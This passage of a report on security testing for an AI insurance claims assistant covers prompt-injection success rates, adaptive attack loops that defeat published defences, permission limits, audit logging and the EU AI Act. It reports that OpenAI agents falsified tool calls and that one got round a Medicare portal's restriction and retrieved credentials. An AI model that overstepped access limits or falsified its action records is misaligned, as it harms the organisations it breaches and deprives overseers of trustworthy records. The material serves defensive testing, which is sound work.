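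Other developers' models did worse in Anthropic's September comparison. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2 per cent of the time against the best of them, and between 24 and 53 per cent of the time against most. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, reports 8.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0 per cent for its predecessor, on almost the same number of attacks. The two companies' methods are similar enough to show the general trend, but not to rank models a few points apart. OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards on, while Anthropic left out safeguards specific to prompt injection. Gray Swan also finds that models do worse if competitors have attacked them directly, so Anthropic reports results only for models that competitors had not directly attacked.

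Independent tests suggest that the same model can be safe in one setting and vulnerable in another. *LivePI* (2026) planted instructions in different places that an agent reads. Instructions in emails succeeded 2 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the model, while those in group chats succeeded against every model tested. *LivePI* attributes this partly to how the agent program handled chat messages, which a better model would not have changed. VentureBeat found a similar contrast in Anthropic's card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The model withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but when it operated a computer through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time.

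A newer model is not always safer either. In *INFUSE* (2026), attacks succeeded in 26.3 per cent of runs against GPT-5 but in only 8.4 per cent against the smaller GPT-5 Nano. Attacks also made agents worse at their users' tasks. A hostile letter can therefore harm the insurer without obtaining a payment, if it stops the assistant from processing the claim properly. This reduces resistance in the sense of keeping operations going.

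The insurer cannot apply any of these rates to its own system, because none of the tests used its fine-tuned model, tools or documents. It has to run its own tests, with a hostile document in every place where outsiders' text can enter: uploads, emailed invoices, scanned letters, and notes that a handler has copied from a customer.

### What a number of attempts can prove

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

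1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 1 per cent and *n* = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. An attacker who uploads a hundred letters will therefore probably break in, even though the success rate per letter looks small.

The formula also gives an upper bound on the success rate when no attempt succeeds. If the true rate were 1 per cent, the chance of 300 attempts all failing would be only about 5 per cent, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Testers who make 300 attempts without a success can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives approximately the same bound, so lowering it to 0.1 per cent would take 3,000 attempts without a success.

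Both calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance. Published results show that this is wrong even for ordinary test attacks:

| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |
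| Claude Fable 5.1, current Gray Swan benchmark | 0.1% | 15 | 1.5% | 1.0% |

The first row comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the others from the sources already named. In each case the formula predicts too many break-ins, because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks never succeed in half of the insurer's scenarios and succeed 2 per cent of the time in the other half. The average success rate is 1 per cent, so the formula predicts that after 100 attempts on each scenario, attackers will have succeeded in 63 per cent of the scenarios. The actual figure would be about 43 per cent.

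In the coding test, attackers made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. About 45 of the 8,000 attempts succeeded, or 0.56 per cent, and at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. A report could give either figure, but the number of scenarios is usually more useful to the insurer, because an attacker needs to find only one that works.

The choice of unit also affects the confidence bound. With a set of safeguards called auto mode, attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 scenarios, with ten attempts in each. Dividing 3 by 1,290 attempts gives an upper bound of 0.23 per cent. However, attempts at the same scenario are not independent, and dividing by 129 gives a bound of 2.3 per cent of scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts this result with OpenAI's admission, in December 2025, that prompt injection may never be fully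 solved. The result is impressive, but it is compatible with one scenario in fifty still being vulnerable.

The calculation can also underestimate the risk, because an attacker can learn from each refusal and change the next letter accordingly. Suppose his chance of success is 0.1 per cent on the first attempt and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each further one. He then has a 99.5 per cent chance of succeeding within 100 attempts, compared with less than 10 per cent if his chance stayed at 0.1 per cent. Once he has a letter that works, he can upload it to other claims, where it is likely to succeed on the first attempt.

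The 300 attempts, none of which succeeded, give little assurance against someone looking for an attack that was not among them. They put a bound on the success rate only for attacks like those in the test, drawn in the same way.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions measured how much more often attacks succeed when attackers adapt them to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* covers 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by a user to make a model break its developer's rules). Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences.

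The researchers' automated attacks all follow the same loop. A program proposes several versions of an attack, tries them, scores how close each came to the goal, and uses the best to write the next batch. In one variant of the loop, a language model rewrites the most promising attempts. In another, the attacking model is trained on its successes. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

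| Defence | How it works | Success of adapting attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which parts of the input to trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter out suspicious text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters out suspicious text | 71% |
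| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and looks for the same actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Attacks from a fixed list had succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2 per cent against MetaSecAlign. A buyer who had seen only those results would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

The study gave attackers a great deal of computing power and, when they attacked filters, the filter's confidence score after each attempt. Anthropic says of its own tests that real attackers usually do not know exactly what system they are facing, and that repeated attempts increase the risk that somebody notices. This objection is reasonable for many products but carries less weight for the claims assistant, whose original model is public. The attacker would still have to guess at the fine-tuning, the instructions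 and the filters. However, Nasr and colleagues reached a 76 per cent success rate against MELON without using any knowledge of how it worked, so keeping these details secret may protect the system less than the insurer hopes.

Human attackers did better than the programs. On a selection of scenarios both had tried, the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent and the human participants, between them, in all. An insurer that can afford only an automated tool should expect it to miss attacks that a few inventive people would find.

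Developers have since changed their tests, and Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 cites the study as a reason not to rely on fixed lists of attacks. Tests still differ in how far the attacks adapt to the model being tested. In its coding test, Anthropic attacked Opus 5 with a program that had learned from attacking earlier models. This test measures how well attacks learned on those models transfer to Opus 5, but an attacker trained on Opus 5 itself might have done better.

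Testers of the claims assistant could first run a fixed list of known attacks, which takes little effort and can be repeated after an update to check whether the assistant has become more vulnerable. Two of them could then spend eight days trying to obtain a payment on an invented claim, with access to the weights, the instructions and every filter's scores. They would count a success only when the dummy bank has received an order, because a model judging the results can be wrong. In *INFUSE*, a language model counted 19.6 per cent of attacks as successful, while a rule-based check of the same runs counted 15.4 per cent.

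Testers should report how an attack came to succeed as well as how often it succeeds. Suppose the first false payment arrives on the fourth day, after 1,940 failures, and the same letter then works in 31 of 50 repetitions. An average of one success in 1,941 attempts would hide the fact that four days' work produces a letter that works 62 per cent of the time. If nothing succeeds in eight days, the testers can say that two people with full knowledge failed in that time. Nasr and colleagues write that an evaluation can at best fail to prove that a defence is broken.

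### Training and filtering the model

Some defences train the model, or a filter beside it, to recognise and ignore an outsider's instructions. These defences have improved. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker that keeps producing new attacks, and reports that Astra withstood 99.79 per cent of that attacker's indirect injections, compared with 96.23 per cent for its predecessor. Nasr and colleagues' results suggest why this works better than older training. Training on a fixed set of examples gave almost no protection against new attacks, whereas image classifiers have gained real, though limited, robustness from training in which the attacks improve alongside the model. However, the 99.79 per cent figure was measured against an attacker closely related to the one used in training.

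Filters can add further protection. In Anthropic's coding test, a filter that inspects documents and other tool results before the model acts on them cut the success rate of attack attempts on Opus 5 from 0.56 to 0.18 per cent, and the number of scenarios with a successful attack from 13 to 4. In the browser test, auto mode combined that filter with a second one that blocks dangerous actions. Without safeguards, attackers succeeded 31.5 per cent of the time against the older Opus 4.8 and 3.7 per cent against Opus 5. With auto mode, they succeeded in one scenario against the older model and none against the newer, so the safeguards mattered more than the choice of model.

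Training disrupts the user's work little, since a well-trained model still reads every document and carries out the task. Filters disrupt it more because they also stop genuine documents, and Nasr and colleagues found higher false-alarm rates for filters than for the other defences. This is a particular problem for insurers, because garages and doctors constantly send them letters requesting payment, and a filter trained to flag such requests will flag those letters too. If it wrongly stops 1 per cent of 2,000 documents a day, handlers have to release 20 by hand. Testers should therefore run several hundred genuine letters through every filter and report the false alarms next to the attack success rate.

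### Limiting what the model may do

The alternative is to assume that some attack will succeed and to limit what the assistant can then do. The insurer already has two such limits. The payment system pays no more than 500 euros per claim, and the database releases only the file of the customer whom the assistant is serving. Ordinary code enforces both limits without processing the letter, so the letter's wording cannot affect them. The permission check that Arceo and Narsing tested withstood every hostile prompt for the same reason.

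The cap on each claim does not prevent the false payment of 480 euros, which is within the limit. It reduces the loss on each claim, and a daily limit would reduce the loss across claims. With a daily limit of 5,000 euros, a letter that works on 100 claims would cost the insurer 5,000 euros on the first day instead of up to 50,000. But on the day after a hailstorm, 40 honest customers with claims of 300 euros each would need 12,000 euros, and most of them would have to wait.

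Requiring a person to approve payments is stricter. If the assistant makes 300 payments a day and a handler needs two minutes to check each, the checks take ten hours, which is longer than one employee's working day. A handler who approves 300 payments a day may also stop reading them. Checking only payments above 200 euros would save most of that time, but attackers would soon request amounts just below that limit.

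A weaker version relies on the model to ask for confirmation. OpenAI tested this in simulated offices with ambiguous instructions, where the agents could cause harm without any injected text. Adding a written policy on when to ask cut the rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0 to 7.4 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8 to 4.3 per cent for Astra. It did not reduce Astra's rate of data leaks, which was 4.3 per cent without the policy and 4.5 per cent with it. The policy is useful against mistakes, but it is an instruction in the prompt, and instructions injected through a letter may override it. The insurer should put the approval step in the payment system, where the model cannot skip it.

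Another approach controls which information may influence which action. The system labels each piece of text with its source. Whatever the model writes after reading an outsider's letter gets the outsider's label, and the payment tool refuses any order with that label. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft has developed a system called FIDES, which uses information-flow control to block indirect injection by fixed rules. Such a guarantee is much stronger than a success rate because it also covers attacks the testers did not think of, provided that the labels are correct and no information can influence an action without one. Testers can check both conditions.

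The rule would block almost every payment by the claims assistant, because almost every claim contains a letter from outside. Reddy and Gujral note the same trade-off for Copilot, where Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside emails out of the assistant's context. Excluding these emails closes the route EchoLeak used, but the assistant may then leave out information the user needs.

The insurer can recover some of the usefulness by splitting the work. One model, without any tools, reads the letter and fills in three fields: the amount, the date and the garage's registration number. Ordinary code checks that the amount is a number within the limit, that the date is valid and that the garage is on the insurer's list. The model that can pay receives only these values, not the letter. An outsider cannot fit an instruction into these fields, though he can still commit ordinary fraud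 by inventing an invoice. The drawback is that the paying model misses any information that has no field, such as a garage's remark that it has already refunded half the bill.

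## Testing identity, records and the power to intervene

If someone uses a forged letter to obtain 480 euros from the claims assistant, the insurer has to find out who did it, prove it, and stop the next payment. These tasks depend on the remaining subcharacteristics of security.

| Subcharacteristic | Test | Pass condition | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Pose as a person, as the assistant and as one of its tools | The system refuses every impostor and accepts the genuine party | It checks people but trusts any program on the internal network |
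| Accountability | Give an investigator one payment and the logs | She traces it to one person and one program | The logs show only the assistant's account |
| Non-repudiation | Have someone request a payment and then deny it | The records convince an outsider | The insurer could have written the records itself |
| Intervenability | Start false payments and have an operator stop them | They stop before the loss reaches a set limit | The operator needs approval from someone who is asleep |

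### Proving who is behind a request

The tester poses as a claimant by reusing a copied session after the real user has logged out. She poses as the assistant by sending a payment order from another program on the insurer's network, first with an expired certificate and then with one she made herself. She poses as a tool by setting up a false claims database, and checks whether the assistant sends it any credentials. She also types "I am the handler on this claim" into the chat, which should change nothing because identity has to come from the login.

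The draft of 25023 includes a measure for login protections, such as locking an account after repeated failures. Locking stops password guessing, but it also lets anyone who knows the handlers' usernames lock them all out by entering wrong passwords. The tester should try this attack too. Disabling an account for a few minutes, which the draft also mentions, limits the damage.

### An agent that borrows a login

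The quickest way to connect an assistant to existing systems is to let it use the login of the person it is serving. When a handler asks it to add a note, the claims database records only the handler's identity. The log attributes the assistant's mistakes to her, the assistant can do everything she can, and the insurer cannot cut it off without locking her out. If the assistant uses only its own account, the database has no information about whom the assistant is serving, and the assistant becomes a confused deputy, as it did when it paid the forged claim.

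A better design gives the assistant its own identity and identifies both the user and the assistant in each request. OAuth, a widely used family of standards for letting programs act on a user's behalf, already supports this. Its token exchange standard distinguishes *impersonation*, in which a token (a short-lived digital pass) identifies only the user, from *delegation*, in which it also identifies the program acting for her. A delegation token for the claims assistant might let handler 17, through the assistant, read claim 4471 and add notes to it until 14:12. The database then allows only what the handler and the assistant are both permitted to do.

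The tester makes three attempts to use the token: on claim 4472, after 14:12, and from a different program. The third is the most likely to succeed, because many tokens work for anyone who holds them. To prevent this, the database must also check that the sender has the assistant's private key.

Payments need a different rule. A claimant has no permission to pay anyone, so requiring both her permission and the assistant's would block every payment in her conversations. For a payment order, the system must therefore check only the assistant's permission and use the token only to record whom the assistant was serving.

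Correct names also do not prove that the person wanted the action. If a letter in the file makes the assistant add a false note while it is serving handler 17, the note will correctly name both. For important actions, the insurer can have the person confirm the exact amount and recipient on a separate screen and sign them with a key stored on her device.

### Reconstructing one payment

The tester picks a payment of 480 euros that the test copy made at 14:07 on a Tuesday and gives the logs to an investigator, who may not ask the developers for help. A second investigator works separately, and if their answers differ, the assistant fails the test.

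| Question | What the log must contain | Common gap |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | The claimant's login and session, and the assistant's identity | Only the assistant's account |
| What did the model read? | The question, each passage and each tool result, in order | Only the question |
| Which version ran? | Hashes of the weights and system instructions, and the settings used | A name such as "version 3", which someone has since reused |
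| Which tool acted? | The order as the payment system received it, and the result | Only the model's statement that it has paid |

All the entries for one request need the same reference number. If the assistant was serving 40 claimants at 14:07, nobody can match the payment to a conversation from the times alone. The clocks also have to agree, because if the payment system's clock is three minutes slow, the payment will appear to come before the request. In the draft of 25023, a clock that anyone can freely change, such as the one on a user's computer, does not provide a trusted timestamp.

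These records can show that the model read the forged letter, but not that the letter caused the payment. The investigator can test this by rerunning the recorded version on the same input, with and without the letter. If it pays in 44 of 50 runs with the letter and in none of 50 without it, the letter is almost certainly the cause. The assistant's own explanation of why it paid is much weaker evidence, since it may sound plausible but have nothing to do with what happened.

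Non-repudiation requires more than a complete log. If the claimant denies asking for the money to go to a new bank account, she can point out that the insurer wrote the log. A signature made with a key that only she holds would be better evidence, and a signed receipt from the bank would prove that the order arrived. The tester can stage such a dispute by having one colleague deny the request and another decide who is right from the records alone.

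The main measure in the draft is the number of actions proved by the specified methods, divided by the number that need proof. If the testers can prove 47 of 50 payments, the score is 47/50 = 0.94. As with authentication, specifying less can raise the score. ISO/IEC list ordinary logging among the possible methods, so an insurer that specifies nothing stronger could score 1.00 and still lose the dispute with the claimant.

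### Protecting the log

A hash chain makes changes to a log visible. Each entry includes the hash of the one before it, so altering entry 500 breaks the link to entry 501. An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so the insurer sends the latest hash to an outside company once a minute. The administrator can then rewrite only the entries from the last minute without causing a mismatch.

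Using an administrator's login, the tester tries to change an entry in the records, delete one, insert one with a false date and remove the last ten entries. Each attempt must fail or set off an alarm that the same administrator cannot silence.

The assistant should not write the record of its own actions. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) describes what METR found after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. The agents had explored ways to make it look as if they had run different commands. About 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some successfully falsified tool calls, although METR considered the falsification small in scale. For the claims assistant, the payment system should therefore log each order it receives, and the insurer should compare the total with the bank's statement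 every day.

Logging can also stop because the disk is full. ISO/IEC suggest warning administrators when space runs low, deleting entries that are past their retention period or, as a last resort, halting the product. Halting protects the record but lets an attacker stop the assistant by filling the log with long questions. The insurer could halt only payments and let customers keep reading their files. The tester fills the disk of the test copy to see what happens.

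Logging conflicts with confidentiality because reconstructing a payment requires knowing what the model read. Administrators are allowed to read the logs but not the claim files, so if the logs contain the full text of every passage the model read, administrators can see the contents of those files through the logs.

The insurer can log only each document's number and hash, and keep old versions in the retrieval store, where the usual permissions apply. The investigator then needs permission only for the file she is investigating. The hash confirms that she has the right version, but if someone has deleted the document, she cannot recover the text from it. Removing a customer's entries from a hash chain breaks the chain. If the insurer encrypts each customer's entries with a separate key, it can destroy that key instead and leave the chain intact. Nobody can then reconstruct that customer's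 payments, so the insurer has to decide how long it may need the key.

### The Medicare portal breach

Records are of little use if nobody reviews them, however good they are. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government learned of it in September. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the agent was an experimental model without the full safeguards of public products. Its task was to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. When the portal refused it certain information, the agent got round the restriction, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records.

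Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. Services Australia is the agency that runs the portal.

| Interval | Length | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| Breach on 19 June to OpenAI's internal record, by 12 August | Up to 54 days | An alert at OpenAI when an agent runs commands on an outside server, or at the portal when an unknown file appears |
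| Internal record to OpenAI's email, 10 September | At least 29 days | A deadline that starts with the first internal record |
| Email to first reading, 11 September | 35.5 hours | An automatic alert to security staff on duty |
| First reading to portal offline, 15 September | About 4 days | Permission, given in advance, to take the portal offline on suspicion |

OpenAI must have kept some record of the run, because it found the breach weeks later in a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. But it apparently had no timely alert. Building one at that scale is hard, because one false alarm per million runs would still mean 1,000 false alarms per billion runs. An alert limited to agents that write files to other organisations' servers should produce far fewer.

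The portal could also have detected the breach. The agent used no account or password, so a login record could not have identified it. Refused requests would have been an unreliable signal, because ordinary visitors cause them too. But the agent also created a small test file on the server, which members of the public should not be able to do. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an investigation would examine why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The government later published a review's recommendations but not its findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). It therefore remains unclear which alerts the portal had.

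OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he conceded that it is better to inform those affected even with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. Despite the wait, the September email was inaccurate. It reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the later statement, reproduced by IT-Online, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved.

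For comparison, the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days and the most severe within two, according to Fortune (2026). A 15-day deadline from 12 August would have fallen on 27 August, two weeks before the email. The comparison is loose because those reports go to the EU's AI Office, not the victim, and this breach may not have counted as serious under the Act.

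Australia may set its own deadline. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that Albanese said on 10 November that the recommendations his government had accepted included mandatory reporting. Under the text, the government need only "consider" such reporting, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the text sets no rule or start date.

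The last two intervals are the easiest for the insurer to test. Services Australia had a security centre that worked round the clock, but OpenAI's email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. A tester can send a report to the insurer's security address at 2.42 on a Saturday morning and time how long the report takes to reach someone who is allowed to switch the assistant off.

### Stopping, revoking and restoring

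The insurer needs to know how quickly an operator can stop the assistant, whether or not intervenability belongs under security. TS 25058 has four suitable test items: the correctness of a control, its duration, its reliability and the number of operations it needs. However, ISO/IEC list these under user controllability. The insurer runs 20 drills on the test copy. In each, the assistant starts making false payments, and an operator stops them, revokes the assistant's credentials and restores an approved version.

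| Step | Operations | Longest time | Fault that caused the most trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop payments | 2 | 50 seconds | A flood of requests slowed the control page |
| Revoke credentials | 5 | 6 minutes | The login service was down |
| Restore an approved version | 11 | 48 minutes | The backup lacked the search index |

*Correctness* means that a correct instruction works and an incorrect one leaves the system unchanged. The tester therefore also sends stop and restart commands from a claimant's login and from an expired administrator login, and uploads a letter announcing that payments have resumed. The stop switch, like the payment approval step, should be in the payment system, where it can also hold back orders already in the queue.

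The limit on *duration* should be based on how much harm the insurer will accept. If the assistant can make four false payments a minute, each of 500 euros on a different claim, the insurer loses 2,000 euros a minute. An insurer that will accept a loss of 10,000 euros therefore has five minutes, counted from the first false payment rather than from when the operator presses the switch. If the alarm takes three minutes and the operator needs one to decide, a switch that stops payments in 50 seconds is just fast enough. The decision can easily take longer than the other steps. At Services Australia, executives discussed the effects of taking the portal offline before they agreed to it, so the insurer should state in writing that the operator on duty may stop payments without asking anyone.

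Revoking credentials takes longer because some systems accept a token until it expires without checking with the login service. With five-minute tokens, a thief can keep reading claim files for up to five minutes after the operator revokes access. To measure the delay, the tester presents a token issued before the revocation to every system once a second and notes when the last system refuses it.

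To test *reliability*, ISO/IEC suggest injecting faults. The tester repeats the drill during a flood of requests, with the login service down, and with one administrator on holiday. Even if the stop switch works in all 20 drills, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 15 per cent (3 divided by 20), which is poor assurance for an emergency control. The switch needs only two operations, so the insurer can easily test it several hundred times.

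A control that takes fewer *operations* is faster to use at three in the morning, but also easier to trigger by mistake. Stopping the assistant by mistake delays some claims, while restarting it by mistake can lose money, so the insurer can let one person stop it but require two to restart it.

Restoring an approved version may not end the attack. If a forged letter in the retrieval store caused it, the restored model will read the letter again. Restoring can also overwrite the evidence, so the operator should first copy the running weights, instructions and logs. After each drill, the investigator receives that copy and tries to trace one of the false payments.

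## Deciding whether the system is secure enough

The claims assistant scored 0.97 for access, 1.00 for important executable files, 0.90 for the audit trail, 1.00 for authentication and 0.99 for resistance to hacker attacks. The mean of these scores is high, at 0.972, even though the system failed to protect its fine-tuned weights. The file of weights was one of the six confidential items that the testers opened without permission. A backup program had copied it to a folder that every handler can read.

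### Why the average misleads

A mean is a poor measure of security because a good result in one place does not make up for a bad one elsewhere. Perfect authentication, for example, does nothing to stop a handler who has already logged in from copying the weights.

Ranking repairs by how much they raise the mean would also put the wrong ones first. Closing the folder would raise the access score from 194/200 to 195/200 and the mean from 0.972 to 0.973. Logging the two missing types of event would raise the mean to 0.992, an improvement twenty times as large. If anyone could open all 200 items, the mean would still be 0.778.

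Other ways of combining the scores do little better, because they can't correct for the access formula having treated the weights as one item in 200. If access counts for half of the total, the result is 0.971. Taking the lowest score instead of the mean gives 0.90, which would suggest that the logs are the main problem.

*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI, and Multimodal Systems* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting a separate result for each quality. An evaluator who needs a single figure for a particular decision may compute a weighted one, but must declare and justify the weights before scoring. Under one of the framework's vetoes, an agent that takes unsafe actions in at least 20 per cent of cases gets the lowest safety rating, however well it does otherwise.

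The veto is a good idea, but this threshold is far too lenient for an insurer. An assistant that made 300 payments a day could get 57 of them wrong without reaching it. Raza and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework still needs empirical validation.

### Setting the conditions before the tests

The five stages of an evaluation in ISO/IEC's *Quality evaluation framework* (2024), the standard numbered 25040, put most of the decisions before the first test. The insurer could use them as follows:

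1. **Define.** It states that the purpose is to decide on release, and names the version and the people who will use the result.
2. **Design.** It chooses the measures and writes down which results will count as a pass.
3. **Plan.** It assigns testers, days and a test copy.
4. **Execute.** The testers run the tests and record what happened.
5. **Conclude.** The insurer compares the results with the conditions from the second stage and reaches a verdict.

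ISO/IEC give no guidance on using the results, so the insurer has to write its own conditions. The system cannot be released with certain failures, and with others it can be released only if an authorised person signs an exception.

| Condition | If it fails | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody without permission can read the weights, system instructions or tool credentials | No release | Failed: every handler can read the weights |
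| No claimant can obtain anything from another customer's file | No release | Met in every attempt |
| The logs record every payment and every change to permissions | No release | Met: the missing events are password changes and printouts |
| An operator can stop payments within five minutes of the first false one | No release | Met, with ten seconds to spare |
| No attack technique works more than once in 20 attempts | Signed exception | Failed: one technique worked ten times |
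| Handlers cannot open claim documents outside their caseloads | Signed exception | Failed: five documents were open |

The insurer cannot release the assistant because access fails, even with a score of 0.97. The logs pass despite having the lowest score. Closing the folder takes a minute, but it does not recover any copies handlers have already made, so the insurer also has to find out who opened the file.

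If the insurer wrote the conditions after seeing the results, a team with a deadline could argue that handlers are trusted staff and that the folder hardly matters. The insurer may still change a condition later, for instance because a test measured the wrong thing, but it should record the old condition, the result under it, and who changed it and why.

A limit is easiest to defend if it is based on a harm. The five-minute limit is based on the loss the insurer is willing to bear. The limit of one success in 20 attempts is only a convention, and the insurer should say so. Testers must also be able to check a limit in the time they have.

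### Accepting the remaining risk

Suppose the insurer closes the folder, finds that nobody had opened the file, blocks the technique that worked, and passes the repeated tests. Some risks remain, and it writes them down:

| Remaining risk | Limit on the harm | Who accepts it, and until when |
|---|---|---|
| Handlers can open five documents outside their caseloads | The logs show each opening | Head of claims, until the database update in March |
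| A forged letter obtains a payment | 500 euros per claim, 5,000 euros a day | Finance director, for six months |
| Two administrators conspire to copy the weights | None once the copy is outside | Chief executive, for a year |

Someone accountable for the losses, not the tester, should sign off on the system as secure enough. Financial losses are the simpler case because the insurer is risking its own money. If a medical report leaks, the customer suffers most of the harm, and nobody has asked her whether she accepts that risk, so the conditions for leaks should be stricter than those for financial losses.

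European standards will probably leave this judgement to companies too. CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management*, a draft standard from CEN and its sister organisation for electrical standards, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. (A provider is, roughly, the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name.)

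### Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a cybersecurity rule for high-risk AI systems. Under Article 15(5), such a system must be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the technical solutions must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for the following:

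| Named in Article 15(5) | Example | Under the ISO definition |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | A garage plants a trigger phrase in past claims | Integrity, if the owner has specified who may add what |
| Model poisoning | The downloaded weights contain a backdoor | Integrity, if someone changed the model without permission |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | A faintly altered photograph turns a dent into a write-off | Unclear: resistance, or only robustness |
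| Confidentiality attacks | Someone works out from the answers who made a past claim | Confidentiality |
| Model flaws | Another weakness in the model that an attacker can exploit | Depends on what the attacker gains |

The altered photograph was hard to classify under ISO/IEC 25010 because nobody had read or changed anything without permission. Article 15(5) expressly covers it. It does not name prompt injection, but text that makes the assistant pay a false claim clearly alters the system's outputs.

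The ISO definition is broader in other respects. Under it, a crash alone can cause an integrity failure, whereas Article 15(5) of the Act applies only when a third party is involved. The Act deals with errors and faults separately, in Article 15(4). It is also debatable whether a claimant with her own login is an "unauthorised third party". The sensible reading is that she has permission to ask questions but not to manipulate the answers.

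An assessor who wants to cover all of security as ISO defines it must also look at other articles. In a summary table based on the provisional text of the Act, Kelly and colleagues match confidentiality with Article 10, on data, and accountability and non-repudiation with Article 12, on record-keeping. The table does not include authenticity.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an EU law that amends the Act, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for purposes the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products, such as lifts, that certain EU safety laws already cover.

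The claims assistant is probably not high-risk. The Act's list includes systems that assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance, but the assistant handles claims. If the insurer started using it to set health premiums, Article 15(5) would apply even though the software was the same.

### General-purpose models with systemic risk

Article 55 of the Act separately requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its preamble mentions accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, theft, and attempts to get round safety measures.

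This duty is more about keeping a dangerous model from people who would misuse it than about the correctness of its answers. An assessor would therefore look at who can copy the weights, who can enter the data centre and which attackers the provider has planned for. RAND's security levels suit this assessment better than a score out of 1. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Omnibus's new dates for high-risk systems do not affect it.

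Fine-tuning on 60,000 claims takes far too little computing power to bring the insurer under Article 55, but its supplier may be covered. Protecting the weights from theft is pointless once the supplier has published them, but protecting them from tampering before publication still matters to everyone who downloads them.

### Standards and guidance for assessors

Four documents cover AI security in more detail than the Act does: *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body; *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (prEN 18282, 2026), from CEN and CENELEC; ISO/IEC 27090, on security threats to AI systems; and a set of control overlays from NIST.

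| Document | Status | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223 | European standard since December 2025 | No, unless a contract or a law refers to it |
| prEN 18282 | Draft | No |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Still a draft in May 2026 | No; it will contain guidance, not requirements |
| NIST overlays | In development since August 2025 | Not for private companies, unless a contract refers to them |

ETSI set out 13 principles, from design to disposal. The Estonian standards body, in its catalogue entry for EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no directive or regulation behind the standard. An assessor has to distinguish "shall", which marks a requirement, from "should", which marks a recommendation. ETSI require companies to:

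- keep an inventory of their assets and how these connect
- give the AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function
- test the system before release and again before deployment
- rerun evaluations on any released model that they intend to use
- test their plans for incidents and recovery

The fourth requirement prevents the insurer from relying on its supplier's test results. But ETSI recommends, and does not require, independent testers and new security tests after a major update. A company could therefore conform to the standard even if no outsider had ever tested its system.

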